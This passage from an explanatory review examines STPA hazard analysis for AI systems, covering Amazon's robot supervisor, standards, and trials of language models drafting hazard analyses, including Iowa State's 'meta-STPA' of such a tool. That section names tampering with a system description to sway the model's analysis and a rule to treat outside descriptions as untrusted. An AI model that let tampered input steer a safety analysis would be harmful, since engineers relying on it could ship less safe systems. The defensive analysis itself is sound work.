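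The proposed remedy is a "runtime safety supervisor", a software layer between the human operator and the navigation software. It monitors for unfamiliar inputs, failing sensors and delays. The original design only let the robot continue or make an emergency stop, but the supervisor can also slow it down.

In March 2026, Amazon was still working on the analysis, the design and the simulations. It had not yet scheduled a 30-day pilot with ten robots or a six-month trial with 120, so tests have yet to confirm Negri's statement that the design satisfies all eight requirements. One requirement is also weaker than the constraint it supports. The constraint is that a robot must always stay further from a person than its braking distance, but the requirement allows the perception software to miss up to 2 per cent of hazards. If each of the 50,000 planned test scenarios contained one hazard, the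 software could miss 1,000 and still meet the requirement.

The Aerospace Corporation, which advises US space programmes, has applied STPA to a language system and an image system. The language system reads managers' weekly reports and looks for problems that could affect several customers. Crombie and Byrne (2023), in *Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance*, describe 13 control structures, 155 loss scenarios and more than 100 proposed mitigations. One hazard is that a manager leaves bad news out of the report, which no improvement to the model could correct. They propose better guidance for managers. However, 39 of the scenarios came from applying the same three causes to each control structure, so the template accounts for part of the list's length.

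The image system, meant to find faint objects in infrared pictures of space, was only a concept. The analysis helped show that developers would need tools to examine the data from the system's monitors. Crombie and Byrne conclude that the language case "proved" STPA's usefulness, but they did not compare it with another method. Their next steps included an offer to help analyse real systems.

Carnegie Mellon University teaches a shorter version of STPA in a course on machine learning in production. In the lecture *Planning for Mistakes* (Kaestner and Vasilescu, 2025), students identify stakeholders, values and losses, and then write a requirement to prevent each loss. The lecturers call this "structured brainstorming" and say they use only the initial steps of STPA. Students then rank the risks by severity and likelihood and use fault trees to look for causes. This makes the method much easier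 to teach, but it leaves out the control structure, which analysts use to find missing feedback. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute also offered a webcast introducing STPA for AI systems in April 2026.

### Standards and the law

J3307 defines what counts as an STPA, so that a customer can demand one in a contract or a company can use the standard to support a claim of compliance. It does not require anyone to perform an STPA. Thomas and Young say that some government bodies, large organisations and supply chains now do, but do not name them.

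An older SAE International document, J3187, *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Recommended Practices for Evaluations of Safety-Critical Systems* (2023), is a set of recommendations. It states that STPA "may be applied" to safety-critical systems in any industry, whereas the February 2022 version covered only systems related to cars. In September 2023, SAE International added an appendix on the safety of the intended functionality, which concerns dangers that arise when nothing has malfunctioned. For example, a camera may work perfectly and still not recognise a pedestrian against a low sun. STPA is well suited to such dangers, which are common with learned components.

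ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in cars, requires companies to identify hazards systematically. *An LLM-Integrated Framework* quotes a note in the standard that lists FMEA and HAZOP as suitable methods. In HAZOP (hazard and operability study), a team applies guide words such as "more", "less" and "late" to each part of a process. The note doesn't exclude STPA, but a carmaker looking for an approved method would find these two older methods first.

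Negri maps Amazon's robot framework to six articles of the European Union's AI Act. For example, he uses the links from losses to requirements as technical documentation under Article 11, and the requirements themselves as part of the risk management system under Article 9. He also maps it to the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). These mappings are Amazon's own interpretation, and they show how a company might use an STPA as evidence of compliance, but they don't show that the law requires one.

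### Drafting an analysis with a language model

Hong, Timperley and Kästner propose in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* that a language model could do much of the drafting for developers with no safety training. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to analyse a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. The process ran as follows:

1. List everyone the app could affect. They found 20 stakeholders, including local businesses and the organisations that manage trails.
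2. List what each stakeholder values and turn each value into a loss. This gave 145 losses.
3. Look for hazards behind each loss. This gave 1,159 hazards, in a few minutes and for less than two dollars.
4. Merge similar hazards under human supervision, which left 50.
5. Suggest safeguards for each hazard. The model proposed 10 to 15 each time, and the researchers chose, changed and combined them.
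6. Draw the new control structure and check each safeguard for unsafe control actions and their causes.

The researchers say that without the analysis they would not have anticipated some hazards, such as the app recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas. They had also added a dashboard so that an operator could monitor the app, but in step 6 they found that nothing ensured the operator looked at it or kept responding after too many notifications. So they added automatic alerts, a process for eliminating false alarms, and a person to check with the operator every month.

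Many of the entries were less useful. One hazard, that the app did not support customisation, nearly repeated the loss it was meant to lead to, "lack of personalization". Another hazard was that the app lacked a central dashboard. This is a missing solution rather than a dangerous state, so the analysis was almost certain to recommend a dashboard.

The low price also covers only part of the work. Reading all 1,159 hazards at one minute each would take more than 19 hours. Ten to 15 safeguards for each of the 50 merged hazards would mean 500 to 750 proposals to judge. Hong and colleagues designed safeguards for only three hazards, and they acknowledge that the analysis quickly became unmanageable. Their position paper has one worked example, so it shows that a model can produce a broad list cheaply, but not that the list is better than one a few developers could write in an afternoon.

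### How often is the model wrong?

*Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), an early trial of STPA with ChatGPT, found the results unreliable without human intervention. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini perform STPA without help and found weaknesses in both. Siddique summarises three other trials that give error rates, and *An LLM-Integrated Framework* adds its own.

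| Trial | What the model wrote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diemert and Weber | Answers to hazard analysis questions | 64% contained something useful |
| Charalampidou and colleagues | Unsafe control actions | About half needed expert correction |
| Qi and colleagues | HAZOP scenarios, using four models | 19% to 37% were valid |
| *An LLM-Integrated Framework* | 50 unsafe control actions | 78% were correct and useful |
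| *An LLM-Integrated Framework* | 50 loss scenarios | 98% were correct and useful |

The percentages measure different things, so they do not show steady progress. An answer can contain something useful and still be wrong. According to *An LLM-Integrated Framework*, fewer than half of the outputs in Diemert and Weber's trial were correct.

The 98 per cent figure is too high. GPT-4o was analysing an aircraft's wheel brakes, but the prompt also included hazards from other example systems in the *STPA Handbook*. Of the 50 loss scenarios, 22 were about those other hazards, such as a communication error that prevents a satellite from collecting scientific data. The reviewers rated all 22 correct and useful, presumably because each was a reasonable statement about some system. Only 27 of the 50 scenarios, or 54 per cent, were useful for the brakes. The *Handbook* is also public, so the model may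 have seen the brake example in training.

The unsafe control actions were better. Each had to include a command from the diagram, so all of them concerned the braking system. This suggests that a model needs a fixed structure to stay on the subject. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are now old, and newer models may make fewer mistakes. However, the reviewers also made a mistake when they approved a satellite failure in an analysis of brakes, and a newer model would not have prevented them from doing so.

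### Applying STPA to the tool itself

If engineers rely on a language model to draft hazard analyses, its mistakes can make real systems less safe. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh and colleagues at Iowa State University therefore apply STPA to their own drafting tool, an analysis they call a "meta-STPA".

The tool has five controllers: the language model, a set of automatic checks on its output, a step that compares several models' answers, a gate that blocks the export of reports with unresolved errors, and the engineer on call. The analysis found ways these controllers could fail. An engineer could send out a report that still contains errors. The comparison step could report total disagreement because two models gave the same controller different names. Someone could tamper with a system's description and so influence its analysis.

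The researchers used these hazards to derive eight principles for running the tool. These include logging every call to the model, recording which version of the model produced each result, and treating descriptions from outside as untrusted. Another 21 principles cover the content of an analysis. For example, the model must consider all four types of unsafe control action, must not invent safety standards, and must write measurable constraints.

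Ordinary software enforces some of this. It creates an empty entry for every combination of control action and type, and the model has to fill in each entry or explain why the combination does not apply. The model therefore can't skip a type, though it can still fill every entry with something irrelevant. Other checks flag vague words such as "adequate" and "timely".

In one test, Tetteh and colleagues gave a language model 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes, such as citing a standard that does not exist, and scored each response from 0 to 2 for safety. The average score was 1.03 with no principles in the prompt, 1.05 with a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 1.85 with the 21 content principles. This is good evidence that specific instructions work better than general ones. But the researchers wrote both the principles and the scoring rules, so the test measures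 how well the model avoids the mistakes they had in mind, not whether it finds the right hazards.

Adding the eight principles for running the tool did not improve the scores. The researchers had expected this, because a single answer to a request does not test the logs or the export gate.

In another test, the tool analysed itself, and the researchers searched the output for keywords associated with each principle.

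| Models | Content principles found | Principles for running the tool found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 18 of 21 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 12 of 21 | 3 of 8 |

Tetteh and colleagues conclude that capable models can derive the principles from the tool's design, but the prompt already contained all 29 principles, which weakens the evidence. The models were not simply copying them, since they hardly ever produced the eight principles for running the tool when given the same prompt to analyse hardware such as an infusion pump. Still, a fair test of derivation would leave the principles out. The researchers did this only with the GPT pair, which found an average of 4.7 of the eight without the principles in the prompt and 3.0 with them.

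The keyword-search score also depends on how much text the models write. A longer description of the same tool, with no new components, raised the GPT pair's score from three to eight. An earlier run suggested that more principles in the prompt led to more matches, but the effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the run under controlled settings. They also acknowledge that they made no comparison with human experts.

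Their results also varied widely with the choice of model. Given the same instructions for three hardware systems, GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. No expert judged how many in either list were correct, so the longer list could contain more real dangers, more repetition or both.

### Saved labour and lost understanding

Siddique reports that some vendors claim their AI tools cut certification effort by 60 to 80 per cent. Checking the output properly reduces that saving. Suppose a model drafts 320 loss scenarios and 32 of them are wrong. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each scenario will need almost 11 hours, and if she catches 90 per cent of the errors, about three will remain.

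A wrong scenario mostly wastes time, unless it leads to a harmful change in the design. A missing scenario can be more dangerous, and the reviewer cannot find it by checking the draft. Siddique argues that a draft also makes people less likely to look for what it leaves out, for four reasons:

- The draft sets the terms, so the analyst thinks of hazards similar to those already listed.
- Checking the draft takes time that the analyst could spend searching for other hazards. Siddique estimates that it takes 60 to 70 per cent of the effort.
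- An analyst who thinks of a hazard that the model did not mention may doubt it and drop it.
- Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may allow less time for the analysis.

In Siddique's model, these effects multiply. If each left an analyst with 80 per cent of her ability to find hazards, all four together would leave her with 41 per cent. The model is theoretical, and these percentages are not measurements. The closest experiment he cites involved 758 consultants, whose performance fell by 19 percentage points when they used AI on tasks beyond its abilities. They were not analysing hazards, but the result suggests that analysts could do worse with a poor AI draft than with no draft.

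The remedy is to change the order of work so that the model cannot influence the analysts' first thoughts. The analysts and the model can work separately, with a lead analyst merging their lists, or the analysts can finish their own list and then ask the model what they missed. When the lists are made separately, their overlap is also a useful guide to what is still missing. The overlap is little help if an analyst starts from the model's list, because she may simply have accepted the items on it.

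Both arrangements save less time than a draft would, since people still do a full analysis. Language models can save time more safely on clerical work. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework*, GPT-4o matched hazards to the losses they could lead to in five of the *Handbook*'s examples. It found every link in the *Handbook* and suggested some extra ones, several of which were valid. For instance, it linked unnecessary exposure of a non-patient to radiation with physical injury to a non-patient, which the *Handbook* did not. A person can check a suggestion like this in seconds, and a wrong one does little harm.

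A team learns things by doing the analysis that error rates do not measure. At Veterans Affairs, many groups assumed that the health IT team checked old rules. A language model working from documents that reflected this assumption could have drawn a complete control structure with a controller that did not exist in practice. People who talk to each other while drawing the diagram may discover the mistake. They also know why each constraint is there, which helps them notice when a retrained model or a new use has made it obsolete.

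The same concern applies to automation in general. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025), Melissa Valentine of Stanford University cited a study in which, as an organisation automated more tasks, fewer of its people had the experience to know when to intervene. She worried that AI could stop experienced staff from passing on the knowledge that oversight requires. Hong and colleagues see a similar risk in their own proposal, because developers with no safety training may produce a more superficial analysis. They would keep people in charge of setting the focus and judging severity, and hope automation will let the few available safety experts help with more projects.
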